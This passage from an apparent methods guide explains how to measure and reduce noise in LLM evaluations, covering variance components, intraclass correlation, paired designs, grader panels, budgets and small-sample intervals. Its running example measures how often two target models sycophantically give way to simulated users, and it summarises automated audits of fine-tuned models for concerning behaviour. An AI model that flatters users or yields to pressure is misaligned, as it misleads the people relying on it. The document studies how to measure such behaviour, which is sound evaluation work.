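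Messing recommends a pilot of at least 30 items, three prompt wordings and five repeats (about 450 calls), with more than one grader on some items. In Messing's simulations, a decision study identified the most useful change to the design 98% of the time when the statistical model's assumptions held. When the assumptions failed, its variance estimates were off by at most 9%.

The subtractions in steps 2 and 3 are easy to forget. Without the one in step 3, the scenario component would be 0.064, about 60% too high. Wang tested the equivalent correction on comparisons of two models with five answers per question. Without it, the estimated variance between questions was typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions, because adding questions doesn't reduce an error present in every question.

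Keeping the scores for each question also helps. A researcher who has only the total score from each of five runs can estimate the noise from the spread of those five totals, but the estimate is very rough. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions that the model got right half the time, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate based on the scores for each question.

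### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose summarising the components in one number, the intraclass correlation (ICC). For scores within a conversation, this number measured how much turns resemble each other. Here it measures how much repeated attempts at the same question do:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_b}{\sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_w}$$

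The variance between questions is $\sigma^2_b$, and the variance between attempts at one question is $\sigma^2_w$. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if an agent always gets the same result on a given question, and 0 if all the variation in its results is between attempts at the same question.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test that requires agents to search, calculate and use tools. The within-question variance in the table is calculated from their other figures. It includes any inconsistency in o4-mini's grading, which they did not measure separately.

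| Agent and difficulty | Accuracy | Variance between questions | Variance within questions | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

On the hardest questions, GPT-5's ICC is about twice GPT-4o's, but its variance between attempts at the same question is also about twice as large. GPT-4o failed nearly every attempt, so its results hardly varied between attempts or between questions. Its ICC is low because the questions differed so little in difficulty for it. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is much more consistent as well as more accurate, but the difference in ICC alone doesn't show greater consistency. Interpreting an ICC also requires the variance within questions, which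 they recommend reporting.

They also advise 8 to 16 attempts per question for the easier levels and at least 32 for the hardest, because the estimated ICC keeps falling up to those numbers. Much of that fall seems to occur because their formula uses the raw variance of the question averages as the variance between questions, without subtracting the within-question variance divided by the number of attempts. For GPT-5 at Level 1, this omission alone would raise the ICC from 0.77 to 0.80 with two attempts per question, and the published value for two attempts is 0.797. With the subtraction, a smaller pilot would give a less precise estimate, but not one that is systematically too high.

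An average rate can be accurate even when the ICC is low. In the sycophancy study, the ICC for any one grader is 0.04/0.14, or 0.29, and Mustahsan and colleagues would call anything below 0.50 poor reliability. But for a yes-or-no score with one conversation per scenario, the standard error of the rate depends only on the total variance, so the ICC doesn't affect it. A low ICC does show that repeating conversations would help. If it were 0.95, repeats would give almost the same results, and only new scenarios would be worth adding.

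When the total number of attempts is fixed, new questions are always at least as good as repeats. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_b}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{nT}$$

for *n* questions with *T* attempts each. The second term depends only on *nT*, the total number of attempts, whereas the first shrinks as *n* grows. This is why 200 scenarios with one conversation each beat 50 scenarios with four. Repeats become the better choice when good new scenarios are hard to write, or when the researcher needs to know how a target behaves in a particular one.

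Another formula in the paper treats all attempts as independent and would give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for GPT-4o at Level 1. The intervals that Mustahsan and colleagues report correspond to a standard error of 4.4 points, which is right for 53 questions.

The ICC also shows when a rule of thumb from Wang is safe. Wang found that the variance of the difference between two models on the same questions is usually about *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one model's score. If the same questions are hard for both models, the rule assumes an ICC of 0.5. In the sycophancy study, where the ICC is 0.29, the rule would give a variance of 0.14 for the difference, but the conversations and grader calls alone contribute 0.20.

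In NIST's work, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same problem, but their performance varied more from problem to problem. Adding questions would therefore improve the precision of the estimated score more on the table task, while repeating attempts would improve it more on the logic task.

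### Graders in a safety benchmark

Messing applied the full decomposition to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Three graders judged whether 141 responses from four target models were safe, with five prompt wordings and three temperatures, repeating every combination eight times. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

The interaction between items and graders was the largest component, at 43.9% of the variance of a single verdict. The graders disagreed more about which responses were safe than about how many were. Prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Messing treats the graders as fixed, so these shares exclude differences in their overall severity. A researcher who reran one grader many times and reported the spread would have missed the largest component.

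Extra repeats would have reduced the standard error only slightly. Messing projects that using three graders and three prompt wordings without repeats cuts the error by 49% compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, costs 120 times as much as using one of each and reduces the error by only another 3%.

A grader can be erratic on particular items, as with Tamba's borderline cases, and still produce a stable average, because its flips largely cancel. If 6% of the 141 items were coin flips for a grader and the rest never changed, regrading the whole set would move the overall rate by only about 1 percentage point. Averaging over the full design divides the call component by 16,920 (141 items × 3 graders × 5 wordings × 8 repeats), but divides the item-by-grader interaction by only 423 (141 items × 3 graders).

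The pattern is different when a test has correct answers. On 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that 43% of the variance came from differences in question difficulty and 21% from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular questions. Variation across repeated answers contributed 20%, and the wording of the prompt contributed less than 1%. The test used no grader, so none of the variance came from grading.

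### What a pilot can miss

Three graders give a very poor estimate of how much graders differ. If their rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the usual 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.6 to 31 points. With twelve graders, as in Sunkavalli's essay study, the interval would run from 3.5 to 8.5 points. Messing found that with only three levels of a source, nominal 95% intervals contain the true value 80% to 90% of the time. He recommends a parametric bootstrap, a simulation-based method that widens the intervals.

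The components also depend on which graders, prompts or items are in the pilot. The interaction between items and graders made up 60.6% of the variance when Messing used three closed frontier models as graders for AILuminate, but 28.3% with three open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced all the prompt wordings by paraphrasing one original, so they probably differ less than prompts from five separate research teams would. Messing therefore treats the small prompt component as a lower bound.

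A single unusual level of a factor can produce most of the variance attributed to that factor. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about 20 brands in eight languages, which an automatic classifier had scored as positive or negative. The language of the question accounted for 26.49% of the variance in sentiment scores, but only 5.07% when the English answers were excluded.

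That comparison understates the change because the total variance also fell by 65%, so the language component shrank by about 93% in absolute terms. The brands' share rose from 1.46% to 2.23%, even though their component almost halved. Żatuchin does not conclude that English answers are more negative, because the classifier may behave differently on English text. A new study based on the first set of percentages would have been designed around one language.

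The variance of yes-or-no scores depends on the rate being measured. A target that gives way 17% of the time has a total variance of about 0.14, and one that gives way 2% of the time has about 0.02. Variance components estimated in a pilot on a target that often gives way will therefore overstate the noise for one that rarely does.

*Generalized linear mixed models*, which Keller and colleagues recommend, deal with this by expressing each effect as a change in the log-odds of a yes. In their tests on 22 language models, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did but required more assumptions about the data. Their shares of variance are not comparable with shares on the ordinary scale. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, where 94% of verdicts were "safe", switching to log-odds raised the item-by-grader interaction's share from 44% to 87% for the same verdicts.

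The formula for one target also omits the target-by-grader interaction, which matters when comparing two targets. A grader may be harsher on one target's style than on another's, as when Fiedler's graders marked Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. This effect can't be distinguished from the grader's overall severity in a pilot with one target. Comparing two targets cancels the severity but not the interaction, which Messing acknowledges is missing from the framework.

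*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) builds its analysis around this interaction, treating the tested system, rather than the item, as the thing to be measured. It shows that adding graders reduces the target-by-grader component but adding items does not. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 3 points, a gap between two targets has a standard error of at least 4.2 points with one grader, however many scenarios the study has. With three graders, the minimum is 2.4 points.

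Estimating the interaction requires several targets as well as several graders. Two targets and three graders provide only two independent pieces of information about it, so the estimate is as uncertain as the severity estimate from three graders.

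## Designing a study that separates noise from effects

Suppose the researcher runs the sycophancy study in its original form, with 50 scenarios, one conversation per scenario for each target, and one grader. Target A gives way in 8 scenarios (16%) and target B in 13 (26%). Both give way in five scenarios, only A in three, and only B in eight. The 10-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, and that standard error doesn't include variation from the choice of grader. A design that would have a good chance of settling the question costs about four times as much, and the researcher has to make several decisions before running the first conversation.

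### Say what the result is about

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) compares a model test to a wind tunnel test. Testing two wing profiles in the same airflow and on the same mounting makes the comparison fair, but the measurements describe only those conditions. Similarly, giving A and B identical scenarios does not show whether the result applies to other scenarios, other graders or real users.

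The researcher decides which effects to treat as random and which as fixed. Here, scenarios and graders are random, so the study needs more than one grader. The two simulated users, which come from different developers, are a fixed effect, so the conclusion will name them.

Temperature is also part of this decision. Some researchers favour temperature 0 because they want repeatable results, while others prefer the setting that customers use. Temperature 0 can distort a target's rate and narrow a simulated user's behaviour, so the target should run at its deployment setting and the simulated users should sample their messages. Wang points out that averaging over several answers reduces noise without changing the expected score. Nobody deploys the grader, so it can run at temperature 0 if the provider allows it, but this hardly matters in this study because averaging removes almost all the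 noise from single grader calls.

### Measure the instruments first

The simplest check is to run model A through the whole pipeline twice, labeled "A1" and "A2", exactly as models A and B will be run later. Any gap between the A1 and A2 results is spurious, and its typical size is the study's *noise floor*.

The researcher runs the 30-scenario pilot described earlier with both targets. If two of A's four conversations per scenario are labeled A1 and the other two A2, the gap between A1 and A2 has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. A gap of 4 points would be unremarkable, but a gap of 15 would suggest a fault, such as a grader that can see the labels or a server that changed between the two batches.

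A single control run gives only one sample of the noise. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) ran the same models twice and found that 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed. Two runs cannot show whether a bad period on the server affected one of them as a whole, so that percentage may be less precise than the number of results suggests. Three or four runs on different days would give some idea of how much it varies.

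Researchers can find where the noise comes from by regrading transcripts and rerunning conversations. In the pilot, verdicts disagree 2% of the time when a grader rereads a transcript and 20% when the researcher reruns the conversation, so the conversations account for the other 18 points. To find out how much of that is the target's inconsistency, the researcher can freeze a conversation just before the target's last reply and sample that reply several times. The simulated user's messages then stay the same, so only the target and the grader can vary.

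*Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies methods from wargaming to AI graders, had Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rule twice on the same 378 submissions with the same dice. The number of outcomes that changed between the two rulings was the baseline for judging two deliberate changes, a swap of grader and a swap of the software around the grader. Without that baseline, a reader could mistake ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the swap.

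For a grader that picks the better of two answers, the equivalent control is to show it the same answer twice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) did this with empty answers, answers made only of spaces, and ordinary text, using 40 calls for each. Pooling the three kinds was misleading for Llama 3.1 8B, because that grader treated blank answers differently from ordinary text. Researchers should report results for blank answers and ordinary text separately, and use many different texts. The 40 calls with empty answers all repeated one prompt, so they provide little evidence about how the grader responds to other prompts.

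The same-model control cannot detect a grader's preference for one model's style. A1 and A2 share a style, so a grader that favours A's style over B's will treat them alike, and the control can show no problem even when the comparison of A with B is badly biased.

### Give both models the same test

In a crossed design, the researcher tests both A and B with every scenario, simulated user and grader. The researcher interleaves their conversations in random order, so that a slow server or an unannounced model update affects both. The graders receive transcripts without the models' names, though a grader may still recognise the style of its own model family. The simulated user has to see the target's replies to continue the conversation, so the negative control questions described earlier test whether its persona changed between targets.

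Let $\tau_t$ be the true rate of target *t*, $\alpha_i$ the difficulty of scenario *i* and $\gamma_g$ the severity of grader *g*. The score is

$$Y_{tig} = \tau_t + \alpha_i + \gamma_g + (\tau\alpha)_{ti} + (\tau\gamma)_{tg} + \text{noise}$$

where the terms in brackets are interactions, meaning that a scenario is unusually hard for one target or that a grader is unusually strict with one. Subtracting B's score from A's in the same scenario, under the same grader, gives

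$$(\tau_A - \tau_B) + \big[(\tau\alpha)_{Ai} - (\tau\alpha)_{Bi}\big] + \big[(\tau\gamma)_{Ag} - (\tau\gamma)_{Bg}\big] + \text{noise}$$

The difficulty $\alpha_i$ and the severity $\gamma_g$ no longer appear. The second bracket remains, and adding scenarios does not reduce it because it has the same value in every scenario.

In the pilot, the variance between scenarios is 0.04 for each target. Of this, 0.03 comes from difficulty the targets share, measured by the covariance between A's and B's scenario averages, and 0.01 is specific to each target. Suppose the graders' standard deviation of 5 points is also made up of 4 points of shared severity and 3 points of interaction between grader and target (variances add, so 16 + 9 = 25). If each target had its own scenarios and its own grader, the gap in the original study would have a standard error of 10.3 points. Pairing the targets on the same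 scenarios and grader reduces it to 7.9 points.

Pairing can help much more than that. Wang works through an example with two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
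| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either change alone helps moderately, because the other source of noise remains. The last column gives the smallest observed gap that would count as significant. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times as large. HumanEval has no grader or simulated user to add noise, so a test with long conversations will rarely detect gaps as small.

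*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest paired example with an automated auditor. The study tested whether removing suspicious examples from training data makes the resulting model behave better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on four versions of a chat dataset: the complete set, a random half, a version filtered by a classifier, and a version filtered with the help of forecasts about which failures the data would cause. GPT-5.5 then used Petri to audit the original model and the four fine-tuned ones on the same 1,500 scenario instructions, 100 for each of 15 kinds of failure, and scored how concerning each transcript was from 1 to 10.

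The original model averaged 2.82, the forecast-filtered one 2.91, the one with complete data 2.95 and the one with half the data 3.04. Treating the 1,500 pairs as independent made the intervals far too narrow. When Chen and colleagues resampled whole kinds of failure instead of single audits, the intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide. By the design effect formula, an intraclass correlation of only 0.06 to 0.10 is enough to widen the intervals that much, making the 1,500 pairs equivalent to about 140 to 220 independent ones. With the wider intervals, none of the four models differed clearly from the original. The forecast-filtered model differed by 0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.40.

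In the one reported contrast that held up, the forecast-filtered model scored 0.12 lower than the model with half the data, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25. Even this result is fragile, because the interval barely excludes zero, rests on 15 kinds of failure, and comes from one of several contrasts that could have been chosen. Each dataset also went through only one fine-tuning run, so the audits cannot separate the effect of the data from random variation in that run. A second fine-tuning run per dataset would address this problem directly, whereas another 1,500 audits would not help.

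The wider intervals treat the kinds of failure as a random effect. For a claim about these 15 kinds alone, the narrower intervals would be more accurate.

### One grader or a panel

Some researchers prefer one fixed grader, because it keeps scores from different months comparable and they only have to measure its error rates once. Others prefer a panel, because any single grader may favour one target. For comparing two different models, the evidence supports using a panel, with a reservation.

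*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used four models to grade 1,240 customer-service conversations, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had each attempted the same 155 tasks four times. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini wrongly accepted Claude's failed conversations more often than GPT-4o's, by 22.8, 16.6 and 19.3 points respectively. GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o instead, recognising Claude's successful conversations 22.8 points less often than GPT-4o's. If each agent failed half its tasks, a 22.8-point difference in wrongly accepted failures would shift the measured difference in success rates by about 11 points in Claude's favour, even if the tasks were perfectly paired.

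The transcripts suggest a cause for at least part of this. The shop's policy forbids agents to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, and the two agents differed in how often they did so. A strict grader that checks whether the agent "followed the policy" penalises this, but the benchmark's own scoring does not. An unchanged grader's error rates can therefore vary with the agent's habits.

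Even a panel of graders can be biased, since the first three together would have favoured Claude almost as strongly as any one of them. The researcher should therefore report the gap under each grader as well as the average, and read some of the transcripts on which graders disagree. Rewriting an ambiguous rule may help more than adding a grader. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) applies two success rules to the same saved runs of web agents, which shows how much the rule alone changes the gap. A fixed grader is still reasonable for tracking one model through small updates, if people recheck its errors from time to time.

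### Divide the budget

Generating conversations usually costs much more than grading them. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests emotional support with 20-turn conversations. One batch cost $736 in Chinese and $675 in English, and grading cost comparatively little. The benchmark therefore uses one batch per language for every grader and analysis. This saves money, but all the analyses then share that batch's sampling noise, so agreement among them doesn't show that a second batch would give the same result.

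For the sycophancy study, suppose a conversation costs 20 cents, a grader call 2 cents and a new scenario $1, mostly for a person to check a draft. With $n_i$ scenarios, $n_c$ conversations per scenario and target, and $n_g$ graders, the squared standard error of the gap is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\tau\alpha}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\tau\gamma}}{n_g} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{conversation}}}{n_i n_c} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{n_i n_c n_g}\right)$$

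The pilot's values for the four variances are 0.01, 0.0009, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Scenarios | Conversations per scenario and target | Graders | Standard error of the gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 7.9 points | $72 |
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 6.9 | $76 |
| 50 | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | $226 |
| 50 | 8 | 3 | 3.8 | $258 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | $308 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 3.1 | $356 |
| 400 | 1 | 3 | 3.3 | $608 |

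The researcher chooses 100 scenarios, four conversations and three graders, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Three more graders would be the best use of another $48, if the researcher could find three that are accurate enough. Each simulated user takes two of the four conversations, which costs nothing extra and shows whether the gap depends on the user.

Whether to add scenarios or repeat conversations depends mostly on price. For a fixed budget, the best number of conversations per scenario is

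$$n_c = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance within scenarios}}{\text{variance between scenarios}} \times \frac{\text{price of a scenario}}{\text{price of a graded pair of conversations}}}$$

Pairing leaves only the part of the variance between scenarios that is specific to one target. A graded pair, with one conversation for each target and three graders, costs 52 cents. The formula gives $\sqrt{9.3 \times 1.9}$, or about four conversations per scenario. The best number would be one if scenarios were free, and about 19 if an expert charged $20 for each scenario. The exact number matters little, because for the same $308, anything from two to eight conversations per scenario gives a standard error between 3.6 and 3.7 points.

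Messing provides evidence that poor allocation increases error. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on estimated variance components, with the same number of calls. The gain was smaller on the safety benchmark AILuminate, where trading some items for a more varied set of graders reduced the standard error by 9% at no extra cost.

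Part of the budget should also go to varying the wording of the grader's instructions. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that small choices such as wording and model could shift the labels on business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend separate budgets for prompts, repeated samples and models. In the sycophancy study, each grader could use one wording on half of each target's conversations and a second wording on the other half.

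### Fix the rules in advance

After seeing the results, a researcher can justify almost any threshold or exclusion. Writing the rules down first guards against this, but a rule about a quantity nobody has measured can be worthless. Zhu and Zhang set repeatability thresholds that their graders could not have met, and estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have revealed this. They now recommend running a pilot, simulating the rule, and adopting it only if a sound instrument would pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%.

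Suppose the researcher plans to regrade 200 transcripts and to stop if too many verdicts change. In the pilot, 2% of verdicts changed, so a sound grader should change about four. With a limit of eight changes, a sound grader would pass 98% of the time, and one whose rate had risen to 8% would pass only about 2% of the time. A stricter limit of zero changes would reject the sound grader 98% of the time.

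The number of runs and how they will be combined also need to be set in advance. Zhu and Zhang rule out repeating a call until two answers agree, introducing a majority vote after seeing the results, and dropping answers that disagree with the rest. Choosing when to stop based on the results is just as harmful. A researcher who adds scenarios whenever the gap just misses significance will find significant differences between identical models much more than 5% of the time.

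Exclusions should not depend on which target was involved. Some conversations will fail because a provider blocks a message or a simulated user breaks character. If the researcher removes a failed conversation with target A but keeps target B's on the same scenario, the two can no longer be compared as a pair. The researcher could rerun both conversations once, drop the scenario for both targets if either fails again, and report how many failures each target had. If B's replies cause most of the blocks, the remaining scenarios are no longer a fair sample.

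Claiming that two models are equally safe requires a separate test, because a non-significant gap may only mean that the study was small. The usual method is to choose the largest difference that would not matter and claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within that range. This design has a standard error of 2.6 points for claims about its own three graders, so the observed gap would have to be under about 0.7 points to establish equivalence within ±5 points.

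The plan should also name the unit of analysis. The thirty scored turns in a conversation are combined into one score. Scores from four conversations and three graders are then averaged for each target and scenario, and the final analysis uses the 100 differences between A and B, one per scenario. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by 10.

### Intervals for small samples

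The usual 95% confidence interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the *central limit theorem*, which says that averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, use simulated tests to show that the interval works badly when there are few values. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. If a model never gives way in 50 scenarios, the formula returns an interval from 0% to 0%.

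For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96. For zero cases in 50 it runs from 0% to 7%. For A's 8 cases in 50, it runs from 8% to 29%, compared with 6% to 26% for the usual formula.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested methods for 15 to 100 items and also recommends Wilson for a single rate. For the gap between two models with one yes-or-no verdict per item, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. It adds one imaginary case to each kind of disagreement. If only A gives way in *a* scenarios and only B in *b*, then

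$$p_a = \frac{a+1}{n+2}, \quad p_b = \frac{b+1}{n+2}, \quad \text{gap} = (p_b - p_a) \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p_a + p_b - (p_b - p_a)^2}{n+2}}$$

In the original study, *a* is 3 and *b* is 8, so the interval runs from −4 to 23 points. B could be slightly less sycophantic than A or much more sycophantic.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired data, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage, and the Bayesian one deteriorated beyond about 125 items. Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo all advise against using *bootstrap* intervals, which resample the data, for small tests. On paired yes-or-no data, none of the bootstrap methods Arawjo tried reached nominal coverage, even with 100 items. This is another reason for caution about the Petri study, which resampled only 15 kinds of failure. When items come in groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that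 even clustered standard errors were unreliable in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

### The result of the sycophancy study

In the full study, A gives way in 17% of conversations and B in 26%. The gap is 9 points overall, and 5, 9 and 13 points under the three graders separately. The differences for the 100 scenarios have a standard deviation of 26 points, so the standard error is 2.6 points and the 95% interval for these three graders is 4 to 14 points. The ordinary formula is adequate because each difference is an average over 24 verdicts.

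A claim about other graders has to account for the spread among graders, from 5 to 13 points, which raises the standard error to about 3.4 points. Because three graders give only a rough estimate of that spread, the interval widens to roughly 1 to 17 points. B is therefore more sycophantic than A according to these graders, and probably according to similar ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

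The researcher also repeats the same-model control at full size and finds a false gap of 1.5 points, within the roughly 4 points either way expected by chance in 95% of cases. The gap between A and B is 8 points with one simulated user and 10 with the other, so there is no sign that it depends on which user argues. Two users are too few to support a claim about simulated users in general, and the study has no data on real people. The study still needs human labels for transcripts from both targets before the graders' rates can count as estimates of true rates.

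### What to report, and what benchmarks report now

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the study and to see which kinds of error the interval covers:

- the exact model, provider, temperature and reasoning setting for the target, simulated users and graders, with dates
- all the instructions, including the grader's definition of giving way
- the numbers of scenarios, conversations, graders and calls, and every exclusion
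- how often verdicts changed on regrading and on rerunning, and how often the graders disagreed
- the gap under each grader and each simulated user
- an interval that names its sources, such as "95% interval over scenarios and conversations, for these three graders"

Recording the requested settings is not enough. When Zhu and Zhang tested several providers, settings did not behave as documented in four cases, and one provider rejected temperature 0. They recommend testing each setting and saving the model name returned with every reply. They also ask authors to state whether they specified the model only by name, used a dated version, or ran known weights on their own server.

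An agreement figure depends on which cases it includes. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents in banking, two graders agreed on 97.0% of 4,648 criteria, with a kappa of 0.863. Adding 408 failures that a program had determined raised kappa to 0.912, although those cases could not have produced a disagreement. *Bank-World* rightly reports both values. High agreement with people also does not protect a significance test on the grader's raw scores from false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with 5-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a grader with little random error agrees well with people but still has a small consistent bias, which the test detects as if it were an effect.

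Current practice falls well short of this. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Messing reviewed what counts as error in several well-known benchmarks and a system card.

| Benchmark or document | Variation in the reported interval | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, τ-Bench | No interval | Everything |
| MLE-bench, PaperBench | Repeated runs | Choice of tasks |
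| OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) | Repeated attempts at each problem | Choice of problems |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Repeated trials of each task | Choice of tasks and agent software |
| AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena | Choice of items | Wording and, for AlpacaEval, choice of grader |

The GPT-5 system card warns that its method can make confidence intervals too narrow. Intervals based only on reruns describe a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, not on similar questions outside it.

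Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, shows how much it can matter to leave out sources of variance. The benchmark's leaderboard intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for variation between tasks and between agent programs, using 22,198 trials of 17 models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A developer who will use only one agent program can reasonably leave out the variation between programs, but still needs to include the variation between tasks.
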